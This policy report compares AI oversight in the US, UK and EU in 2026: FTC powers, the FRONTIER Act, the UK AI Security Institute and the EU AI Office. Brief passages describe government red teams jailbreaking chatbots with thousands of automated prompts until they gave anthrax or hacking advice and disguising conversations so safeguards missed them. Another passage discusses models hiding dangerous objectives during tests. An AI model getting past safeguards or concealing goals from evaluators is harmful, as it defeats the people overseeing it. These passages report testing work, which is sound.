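The FTC, which has existed since 1914 and has never had "AI" or "safety" in its name, was investigating leading AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, over possible unfair or deceptive practices and risks to consumers, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026. The law firm Baker Botts expects the FTC to compel executives to testify and companies to produce documents.

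These powers come from the Federal Trade Commission Act. The FTC can issue a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena. If a company refuses, the FTC can ask a federal court to order it to comply, and a company that defies the order can be penalized for contempt. The FTC can also require companies to file special reports on their business, even if it doesn't suspect them of wrongdoing. In September 2025, it ordered seven companies to file such reports about chatbots that act as companions.

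The FTC's power over AI safety depends largely on what a company has told the public. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. If a developer advertised that outside experts had tested a model before release, and they hadn't, the FTC could act. In 2024 it took action against Evolv, which sells AI-based security scanners to schools and other places, over claims about how well the scanners detect weapons. The settlement barred Evolv from making such claims without support and let some schools cancel their contracts.

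A developer that makes few promises is harder to pursue for deception, because it can release a risky model with honest warnings. The ban on unfair practices fills some of this gap. It covers practices that cause, or are likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. An AI agent that breaks into people's accounts might meet this test. A model that could help someone build a weapon is a harder case, because the FTC would have to show that injury to consumers is likely, and the developer could argue that the misuse was someone else's crime.

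The FTC's penalties are also weaker than its power to investigate. It generally cannot fine a company for a first breach of the ban on unfair or deceptive practices. It usually obtains an order, often through a settlement, and can seek more than $50,000 for each later violation of that order. The FTC can compel information quickly, but corrections take longer. They usually come after a product is on sale, because the agency does not test models or approve their release.

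It is uncertain how strictly the FTC will enforce existing law. Ferguson and Trump both promise strict enforcement, but Ferguson is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, which is supposed to let industry take the lead. He has warned against companies using safety fears to lobby for rules that keep out competitors. That view is consistent with a tough investigation of the largest companies, but it makes him less likely to support new safety duties.

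### The bill to write the US centre into law

A statute could give the US centre the powers it lacks, but the bill that has advanced furthest was written to avoid granting them. The AI Security and Innovation Act, apparently the same measure as H.R. 9363, would create a Center for AI Security and Innovation inside NIST. That would be the unit's fourth name, although a clause near the end of the draft still uses the second.

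The duties in the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) are much the same as the centre's present work. The director would evaluate models, publish voluntary standards and set up a process for companies to make "voluntary agreements" on testing. The director could publish evaluations but would not have to, so the halt in publication that began in June 2026 would still be lawful.

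Two clauses in the bill rule out enforcement. Under one, the section gives the director no "regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority". Under the other, the bill cannot be read as giving such authority to the director, the Commerce Secretary or the under secretary who runs NIST. The Commerce Secretary may, but need not, study whether the centre should become an agency and what additional authority it should have. If the secretary did the study, Congress would receive the results within 30 days and would have to pass another law to act on them.

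The confidentiality clause could make enforcement harder. Information that a company gives the centre would be exempt from freedom of information requests, and the centre could publish it only with the company's consent. No federal, state or local government could use the information to regulate the company's related activities. These protections would encourage companies to be frank with testers. But if a developer's records revealed a serious danger, the centre's staff could not pass them to a regulator as the basis for an order, and the regulator would have to obtain the evidence some other way.

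The bill does contain substantive changes. The centre would have a place in any White House process on AI policy and could send its assessments directly to the National Security Council. It could hire up to 15 technical experts outside the usual pay rules and pay them as much as the vice president. Its statutory basis would expire five years after enactment. But the secretary would appoint the director, and the bill sets no fixed term or limits on dismissal, so it would not prevent another removal like Collin Burns's.

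The bill would also authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, though Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate law. That is still less than the centre would need to match its 2024 budget per American developer. Rep. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who wrote the bill, called $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, which would have exceeded the UK institute's budget. He withdrew it because he could not yet say what the right amount was, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The House Science Committee then approved the bill unanimously on 25 June. The bill seems to have gone no further.

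### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte has also worked on stronger rules with Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. In June 2026 they released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind every six months, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The draft would also have written the US centre into law.

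In exchange, the draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years, a form of preemption (federal law overriding state law). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to oppose the freeze. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that they warned technology companies would use it in court against other state measures.

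On 23 July the sponsors introduced H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, which the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes as the legislative text for one part of the draft. They never turned the whole draft into a bill. The table compares the FRONTIER Act as introduced with the bill on the US centre.

| | AI Security and Innovation Act | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
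|---|---|---|
| Duties for developers | None | Publish safety information, manage risks and report serious incidents |
| Inspection | By agreement | Licensed private organisations assess the largest developers |
| Penalties | None | Up to $10 million per violation per day under the emergency power |
| Power to stop a release | None | Commerce Secretary, if a catastrophic risk is imminent |
| State laws displaced | None, but states could not use companies' confidential information to regulate them | New duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting |
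| Status in early December 2026 | Approved by one House committee | Awaiting committee action, with a redraft under way |

The FRONTIER Act covers developers that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations, and its duties grow with the developer's size. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* lists requirements including risk-management frameworks and model cards, which describe a model and its limits. The largest developers would also need continuing assessments by "independent verification organizations". A federal licence for these organisations would go further than the accord, which apparently lets a company hire whomever it likes.

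PolicyRisk's *HR9925* (2026) notes that the bill exempts assessment reports from freedom of information requests, so the government would receive them but the public might not. The bill would also give the licensed organisations broad immunity from lawsuits over the harms they assess, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. Immunity may persuade good evaluators to take on risky work, but it also removes one reason to be careful. The quality of the assessments would therefore depend heavily on how strictly the government grants and withdraws licences.

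The emergency power is the bill's largest addition. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development or deployment of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to a summary by BillTrack50. Because the power extends to development, an order could cover a model that a company uses only internally. The developer could ask for a fast hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court. Congress would receive a copy of every order.

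*FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, so a single violation lasting thirty days could cost $300 million. Wilful violations would be crimes. A very profitable release might still earn more than the fine, but executives would also have to consider a criminal charge.

One sentence in the same section could reduce federal power, because it makes the emergency procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk. The government imposed export controls on Anthropic's models without the hearing that this bill would guarantee. Whether officials could use such controls again would depend on whether a court accepted that they had acted for another reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign adversary. The bill would probably make federal intervention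 more predictable and could make it harder in some cases.

The power would also belong to the Commerce Secretary, whom the president can dismiss at will. An administration that opposes regulation might never use it. The US centre's staff could presumably supply the technical evidence for an order, but the secretary would decide whether to issue it.

### What would happen to state laws?

Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the areas where states have mainly acted. States would keep their general laws, rules for companies and people who use AI, protections for children and rules for their own purchasing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The effect on laws already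 in force would depend on how courts read "new".

Trahan released an outline of a different version on 19 November. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that she had not released the full text. The outline proposes "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override state laws that protect people less than it does but leave more protective ones in force. This is a major change, because a federal law with weak enforcement would no longer prevent a state from doing more. Someone would still have to decide whether a state law with stricter reporting but looser audits counts as more protective.

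The redraft would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) attributes these details to Politico. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

The administration has tried to limit state AI laws without an act of Congress. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. In July 2026 the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement under which federal regulation would override some of these laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC had no authority to override state law. If the group is right, the statement would leave state laws in force, though the threat of a lawsuit could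 still discourage legislators from passing new ones.

### What the new Democratic majorities can change

In November 2026 Democrats won both houses of Congress. Lau and colleagues put the Democratic advantage at 259 to 173 or more in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. When the new Congress meets in January 2027, any bills the old one has not passed will expire. Sponsors will have to reintroduce them, including the two that Obernolte leads.

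The new Democratic majorities will not be able to pass an AI law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to join the Democrats. Trump could then veto the bill. Overriding him takes two-thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Even if every Democrat voted to override, they would need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

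They can change other things immediately, because committee chairs decide which bills get hearings and committees can subpoena companies and officials. A committee could demand the secret testing framework, the US centre's unpublished assessments or a developer's records of a safety incident. A subpoena can compel information but cannot make a company change a model. If an official ignored a subpoena, Congress might have to begin a slow lawsuit or ask Trump's Justice Department to prosecute.

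Congress also controls the budget. The new majorities could try to raise the US centre's funding in a large spending bill, or make some of the money depend on the centre publishing its assessments again. A president is less likely to veto a bill that keeps the government open than a separate bill on AI. The Senate can also refuse to confirm nominees, including a future head of NIST.

It is not clear which committee would lead. In October, Rep. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, had not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming chairs were lobbying against it to protect their own committees' authority. The new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus plans to investigate incidents through its members' contacts in companies and government, but a caucus is a voluntary group of legislators and cannot issue subpoenas.

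### The argument over binding rules

The administration's main argument is that the United States could lose its lead over China if it regulates AI. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", and that a country in the lead can deal better with the dangers. Vance praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them, as Robles reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026). Ferguson also argues that complicated rules give large companies a moat, because they can afford to comply and their smaller competitors can't.

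The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, wants one national standard so that companies don't face different rules in each state. Its chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue he expects from faster adoption of AI, so the figure depends almost entirely on his assumptions about adoption and productivity.

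Critics answer that the government doesn't trust other industries this much. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of cars, which federal staff crash into walls. They publish the results and set national safety standards. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants mandatory incident reports, AI liability rules and government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

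The argument about China is strongest against rules that would delay every release, such as a licence for each new model, and much weaker against incident reporting, which takes some staff time but doesn't hold up a product. The FRONTIER Act's power to stop a model applies only in an emergency, and the administration has itself restricted two American models. The administration therefore seems to object to permanent rules, which would bind officials as well as companies.

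The concern about smaller companies deserves more weight, because audits and paperwork cost a small developer proportionally more. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses it by covering only models above a high computing threshold and placing the heaviest duties on the largest developers. The criticism applies more to the administration's framework, if the coalition is right that only the biggest companies have seen it.

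At a debate in Washington on 1 December, the head of the trade group, the director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center and Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker from Utah, all agreed that AI needs more oversight, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. They disagreed about how much authority Congress should have and whether a national law should override the states. Fiefia objected to any three-year limit on state action because "three years is a lifetime in AI."

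## What can the UK's AI Security Institute do without legal powers?

Like the US centre, the UK's AI Security Institute has no legal power over AI companies. Its staff can share test results with the developer and ministers, and can publish some results. Even so, companies have changed their safeguards after the institute's tests. Successive governments have discussed binding rules for developers since early 2024, but none had introduced a bill by early December 2026.

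### Four names in under two years

The AI Security Institute describes itself as a research organisation inside the British government. It began in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, named after the large models that developers adapt to many tasks. At a House of Lords hearing published by UK Parliament, the committee's chair remarked on the body's "continual name changes", and it has been renamed at least once since then.

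| Name | Period | Main job | Money | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation Model Taskforce | April to September 2023 | Help Britain build and use large models safely | £100 million to start | One full-time researcher on frontier AI when its chair arrived in June |
| Frontier AI Taskforce | September to November 2023 | Assess the risks of the most advanced models | The same £100 million | A small but growing research team |
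| AI Safety Institute | November 2023 to February 2025 | Test advanced models and study their risks | The taskforce's yearly funding, continued | More than 30 technical staff by May 2024 |
| AI Security Institute | Since February 2025 | The same work, with more emphasis on security and crime | About £66 million a year | About 100 |

Ministers created the body and later renamed it without an act of Parliament. When the government launched the institute in 2023, it said the institute would not be a regulator. The early changes were still substantive, because the first taskforce was partly meant to make Britain competitive in AI, whereas the institute concentrated on risks and gained many more specialists.

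The latest figures in the table come from the press. Mint's opinion column *AI oversight* reports that the institute received £240 million in 2025 and has about £66 million a year to spend. At that rate, the award would last a little over three and a half years. A New York Times article, republished by The Indian Express as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, gives the number of employees and puts total government backing at £360 million, which presumably includes earlier awards. The £66 million a year roughly fits the comparison with the US centre's budget in Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

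### What "security" added and removed

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the institute's latest name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Ten days later, he wrote to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications (Kyle, 2025). His examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

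He also announced a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which his department was addressing through other programmes. He told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed".

The government's announcement, DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, quotes Kyle as saying that the institute's work "won't change". Most of the testing did continue, so this was a fair description of the institute's main job, but it is hard to reconcile with a new team and a list of excluded subjects.

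The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) describes the new mandate as broader because it includes more work on cyberattacks and hostile uses of AI, while Rost considers it narrower. The opening of the UK government's earlier *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* supports his view, since it mentions changes to labour markets and the concentration of unaccountable power alongside threats to security.

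However, the institute's focus narrowed less than its new name suggests. In his letter, Kyle warned that danger might come from AI models themselves as well as from people misusing them. Three months later, techUK (2025), a trade association, reported that the institute was still studying human control of AI, the manipulation of opinions and widespread social disruption.

The AI Now Institute, an American research group often critical of the AI industry, had a different objection. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, pointed to the AI Security Institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. She welcomed the prospect of more attention to the dangers of using frontier models in defence, such as security flaws in the models and leaks of sensitive training data. But she feared that superficial checks made in the name of security would lead to these systems being declared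 safe before they were ready. She wanted evaluations "insulated from industry partnerships".

In his letter, Kyle explains why the government wanted defence expertise, but he doesn't answer Khlaaf's point about industry. When the government announced the new name, it also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI to help the economy grow. A government that wants investment from a company and access to its models has two reasons to avoid embarrassing it. But Khlaaf gives no example in her statement of the institute softening a finding, and the institute's later work suggests that it kept looking for faults. The New York Times reported that the institute's staff had found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested.

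### Access by agreement

The institute tests models' capabilities and safeguards under voluntary agreements. In one test that the New York Times watched, four experts asked a chatbot for instructions on making anthrax, and it refused. They then used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it gave a detailed answer. The staff send results like this to the developer.

The AI minister, Narayan (2026), wrote in a parliamentary answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, that the institute had tested more than 30 models by April 2026 and that its staff work with companies "to assess model safeguards and suggest mitigations". Ritchie notes in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that a developer can ignore such advice, even about a serious risk.

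The institute can test models with openly available weights without anyone's permission, because it can download them. But it can do so only after release, and nobody can reliably recall a model once people have copied it.

Voluntary access can also be shallow. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that outside testers, including the institute's, mostly see what a model produces rather than what happens inside it. A model that hides a dangerous objective during a test leaves the same record as a model without one. The paper cites experiments in which simple tools for reading a model's internal activity caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1 percent of honest ones. But those tools needed access to the model's internals, which outside testers don't normally get.

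Seth and Sankarapu want companies to add such evidence to the existing voluntary agreements. Their position paper does not study the institute's own tests, and they accept that testing a model's outputs works well enough for many narrower questions. A legal right to access would help with the remaining questions only if it covered the model's internals.

### What happens when a company declines

Developers face no penalty for refusing to let the institute test their models. In May 2024, a committee of MPs reported that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, although companies had agreed to such testing at the Bletchley Park summit six months earlier. Publicity was the only sanction available, and Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that the committee asked the next government to name the companies that had refused.

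The most serious interruption came on 1 September 2026, when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the institute for testing. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI*. In April, the institute had been the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos model. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told MPs that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to Mythos 5.1, and that his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

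Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until American officials had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* relays that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that officials wanted to secure American systems first. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The request may not explain Anthropic's earlier decision on Mythos 5.1.

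Access then seems to have recovered. On 12 October Narayan said that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he didn't name all of them. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that he credited conversations with the Americans and admitted that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

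The institute lost access without any change to its budget, staff or mandate. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, call the institute highly effective but say the arrangement that depends on early access is under threat. Legal powers in Britain might not have prevented the interruption. Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model there, but the US government could still use export controls to stop an American company from sharing it.

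### Do companies change anything after a test?

People on both sides of the tests say that companies act on the results. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team (staff who attack a system to find its weaknesses), told the New York Times that companies try to fix the problems his team reports and then tell it what they did. When the institute published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, Narayan said that Britain works with developers to find vulnerabilities and "fix them before they are widely used", according to Computer Weekly. Both men have an interest in the institute's reputation, so confirmation from the companies is stronger evidence.

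In September 2025, OpenAI wrote that testers at the AI Security Institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. Some led to engineering fixes, and others to changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies or trained the classifiers that detect dangerous requests. Anthropic reported the same month that British and American government testers had found a way to disguise harmful conversations so that the company's safeguards missed them. Anthropic responded by restructuring the safeguards instead of patching the single flaw.

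Those two statements show that a body without enforcement power can have an effect. However, the companies wrote them and had something to gain from appearing responsible. Outsiders can't tell how many of the institute's reports led to no change. The fixes also left plenty of weaknesses. In 2026 Davies's team needed only about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

Companies also have their own reasons to make the kinds of changes recorded. A developer does not want customers to use its product for bioterrorism, and a free report from expert testers helps it prevent this. None of the accounts describes a company delaying or cancelling a release because the institute objected. Enforcement power would make the most difference in such cases, when fixing the problem would be expensive or lose the company an advantage over a competitor.

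Unlike the AI Security Institute, the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, can demand information and impose fines. TLT's *ICO Secures Data Protection Improvements From Leading AI Developers* (2026) reports that ten large developers, including DeepSeek, Meta, Apple, OpenAI and Anthropic, made or promised improvements after the office examined them. The office says it is monitoring the promised improvements. Its power to fine may have encouraged the companies to act, even without a fine.

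### What the US National Transportation Safety Board can do

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents in the United States and recommends ways to prevent them. It cannot ground an aircraft or fine an airline, but it has reported for years that recipients accept roughly 80 percent of its recommendations. This makes it the obvious example for anyone who thinks a safety body can succeed through good advice alone.

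That figure should be treated with some caution because it is the board's own count. It covers railways, roads, ships and pipelines as well as aircraft, and the recipients include companies and state governments. Recipients can also be slow to accept recommendations. In 1996 a fuel tank exploded on TWA Flight 800 near New York, and 230 people died. That year, the board recommended that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reduce flammable vapour in aircraft fuel tanks, but the FAA did not issue its final rule until 2008.

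The NTSB also has more legal support than its reputation suggests. It can subpoena evidence, whereas the UK institute has no power to compel information. The Secretary of Transportation must answer its recommendations in writing within 90 days and explain any refusal. The FAA, a separate regulator, can then turn a recommendation into a binding rule or order airlines to inspect and repair their aircraft. An airline that rejects the board's advice knows that the FAA may soon make it mandatory.

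No such regulator backs the institute, and no law requires companies or ministers to respond to its findings. The institute doesn't appear to publish how often its suggestions are accepted, though that figure would be useful evidence even without new powers.

Ortega modelled his proposed AI incident agency on both the NTSB, which investigates accidents, and the FAA, which makes rules. A single agency doing both jobs would be simpler to set up than two, but developers might be less frank with an investigator that can also give them orders.

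### The law that has not appeared

The UK Conservative government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* set out a case in February 2024 for future binding requirements on developers of highly capable models. Labour, which won the election that July, promised legislation. It told a parliamentary committee that it would shortly consult on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*.

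The same reply promised to put the institute on a statutory footing to strengthen its voluntary work with developers. Only the proposed binding rules for developers would add new enforcement power.

The government had still not introduced the bill by September 2026, when Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reported no movement under the new prime minister, Andy Burnham. It also reported that the government had rejected a "kill switch" for emergencies. Narayan had told Parliament on 8 July that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. He also said that the institute already had early access to recent models, but that access became uncertain two months later.

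Pressure from Parliament grew in September 2026, when the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for a law covering the whole AI supply chain and a single regulator able to enforce it. The committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* points out that British regulators cannot test AI systems before release or block those with unacceptable risks. The committee wanted stricter duties for riskier systems and lighter ones for the rest.

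Its chair, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, also introduced his own bill to ban artificial superintelligence, which it defines as an AI system that could seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or get around the relevant human authorities. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill would also restrict "precursors", the resources that could contribute to building such a system. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support, which this one lacked.

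In October Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary". The government would consider amending the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before Parliament, to cover AI systems that escape control. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* lists a duty to report serious incidents and near misses among the possible changes. But Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI policy, found "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, she said the reporting duty might apply only to the operators of essential services, who would be the victims of an incident.

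The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published the most detailed proposal, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), on 18 November. It identifies ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of any legal power to access models, require incident reports or halt deployment. It also notes that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

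A House of Commons select committee asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. According to Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, ministers would decide which risks society should accept, the institute would supply technical evidence but gain no power to give orders, and a new regulator would enforce the rules. The regulator could pause risky training, require independent checks of safety claims, delay or ban a release, and suspend a service already in use.

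The institute can influence ministers. On 29 November it wrote to Burnham that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, which seemed to be speeding up development. He read from the letter to senior MPs the next day, in an exchange reproduced in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Burnham said he would chair a new cabinet committee on AI and seek an international "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

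Burnham still relied on companies' consent. According to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, he asked companies to be transparent and offered the institute's help with independent evaluations. The institute will also publish proposed international standards for the G20 to discuss. As of early December, no government bill would require developers to meet those standards or accept an evaluation.

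### Could legal powers cost the institute cooperation?

Developers may speak more freely to testers who cannot punish them. If the institute could fine companies, their lawyers might limit what engineers say, and companies might offer only the access that the law required. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues against making the AI Security Institute a regulator because this would threaten its status as a trusted technical body.

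In *Safety first?* (2024), the Ada Lovelace Institute argued that the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) was failing to provide proper assurance that AI systems were safe, and that new statutory powers should replace voluntary access. This argument grew stronger in September 2026, when three years of trust did not secure the AI Security Institute's access once the White House intervened.

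The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the Tony Blair Institute supports a narrow law on frontier AI safety and objects only to making the testers into regulators. The MPs' plan for a separate regulator meets that objection, at least in principle. Companies might still withhold information from the testers if they expected all of it to reach the regulator. American aviation law partly addresses this problem by keeping the NTSB's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages, while leaving the FAA free to act on the NTSB's recommendations. The House bill on the US centre would protect companies much more, because regulators could not use what companies told the centre.

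Some companies also say they want binding rules. OpenAI's call in September 2026 for mandatory safety requirements and independent assessments weakens the argument that any legal duty would end cooperation. TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* notes that such rules could strengthen rich companies like OpenAI. Supporting regulation in general is also easier than accepting an order to delay a particular model.

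A stronger objection is that Britain has limited reach. American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models, so a British regulator could threaten them mainly with the loss of British customers. A company might give up those customers rather than meet a demand it disliked. A British law would therefore work best if larger markets had similar rules.

### What the international network requires

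The institute also belongs to an international network of similar bodies. Governments agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to cooperate, and the network first met in San Francisco that November as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten founding members were the European Union and nine countries, including Britain and the United States. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" from its name as Britain had from the institute's.

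The members' founding statement commits them to cooperate on research, testing methods and guidance, but it is not a treaty, so a member that skips a joint test or keeps its results secret breaks no law. The network also has no authority over companies. Membership gave Britain no right to test American models in September 2026, when another founding member's government asked companies to withhold them. Rost thinks the network had already weakened because the United States withdrew from commitments to joint testing.

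National laws could make the institute's work matter more. In November 2026 the Australian government proposed requiring frontier AI companies operating in Australia to allow independent evaluations, with a new regulator to enforce this. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) explains that a parliamentary committee then suggested letting companies that train their models abroad meet the requirements through the network's institutes. If Australia adopts both ideas, a test by the British institute could help a company satisfy a legal duty in Australia, though the test would remain voluntary in Britain.

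## Has the EU's AI Office used the enforcement powers it gained in 2026?

In late August 2026, three weeks after its new powers took effect, the AI Office used the mildest of them by sending information requests to more than 30 AI companies. By early December there was no public sign that it had forced a company to open a model for testing, demanded a change or started proceedings for a fine. But unlike the US centre and the UK institute, it could lawfully do all of these things.

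### A unit inside the Commission

The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up the AI Office with a decision of 24 January 2024. The AI Act, adopted that June, made the Commission the only supervisor of general-purpose AI models. The law firm Orrick (2024) explained that the Commission would delegate this job to the office and that national authorities would handle most other investigations under the Act.

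The Act defines the office as a "function" of the Commission rather than a separate agency, and treats any mention of the office as a mention of the Commission, according to the annotated text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a*. In practice, the office's staff talk to companies and examine their answers. They can also open a "structured dialogue", a formal discussion that may come before a request for information or a demand for access to a model. The Commission holds the legal power to make those requests and demands, order corrective measures and impose fines.

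The Commission could therefore rename or reorganise the office on its own, but only the European Parliament and the member states' governments, which passed the Act, can remove the powers. The arrangement's weakness is that the office has no legally protected head, and the Commission, which is led by politicians, makes the final decision on a large fine.

### What changed on 2 August 2026

Since 2 August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have been legally required to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of models that pose a "systemic risk", meaning a risk of harm on a very large scale, must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and cyberattack.

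For the first year the Commission could not enforce these duties. It relied on conversations and on a voluntary code of practice, which companies can sign to show how they comply. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand information, examine models, require changes and impose fines.

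The Commission's full powers over models already on the market before August 2025 begin in August 2027, a year later than for newer models, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. This delay matters less for frontier developers, which replace their leading models every few months, than for companies that still sell older models.

A more serious gap may be models that a company uses only internally. The Act defines a model's provider as someone who develops it and places it on the market. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, argues that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle and that the EU has enough tools to deal with AI systems that escape control. Her argument is easier to defend for a model that is later placed on the market than for one that is only ever used internally.

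### The powers in order

| Article of the AI Act | What the Commission can do | What a refusal can lead to |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and any other information it needs to check compliance | A fine |
| 92 | Evaluate a model itself or through independent experts | A fine |
| 93(1)(a) and (b) | Ask for measures to meet certain duties or reduce a systemic risk | A fine |
| 93(1)(c) | Ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | A fine |
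| 101 | Impose a fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Enforced payment |

The Commission "may request" each of these things, but the European Commission's *Article 101* allows it to fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a request under Articles 91 or 93, or to give access under Article 92. It can also fine a provider that intentionally or negligently supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

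The €15 million figure matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million, because above that level three percent of turnover is the larger amount. The largest developers have turnover well above €500 million.

The European Commission has unusually broad power to evaluate a model. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, sets out the procedure. The Commission can ask for a model's source code, its weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model behaves), and every level of access that the company's own employees have. It can also make the company switch off any logging that would reveal what the testers are doing.

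Paragraph 1(a) of the European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission ask a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of a representative in the EU. It omits Article 55, which sets extra safety duties for the riskiest models. The Commission can demand that a company reduce a systemic risk only after evaluating the model and finding a "serious and substantiated concern". It could fine a company for breaching Article 55 without taking those steps, but the fine would not itself fix the model.

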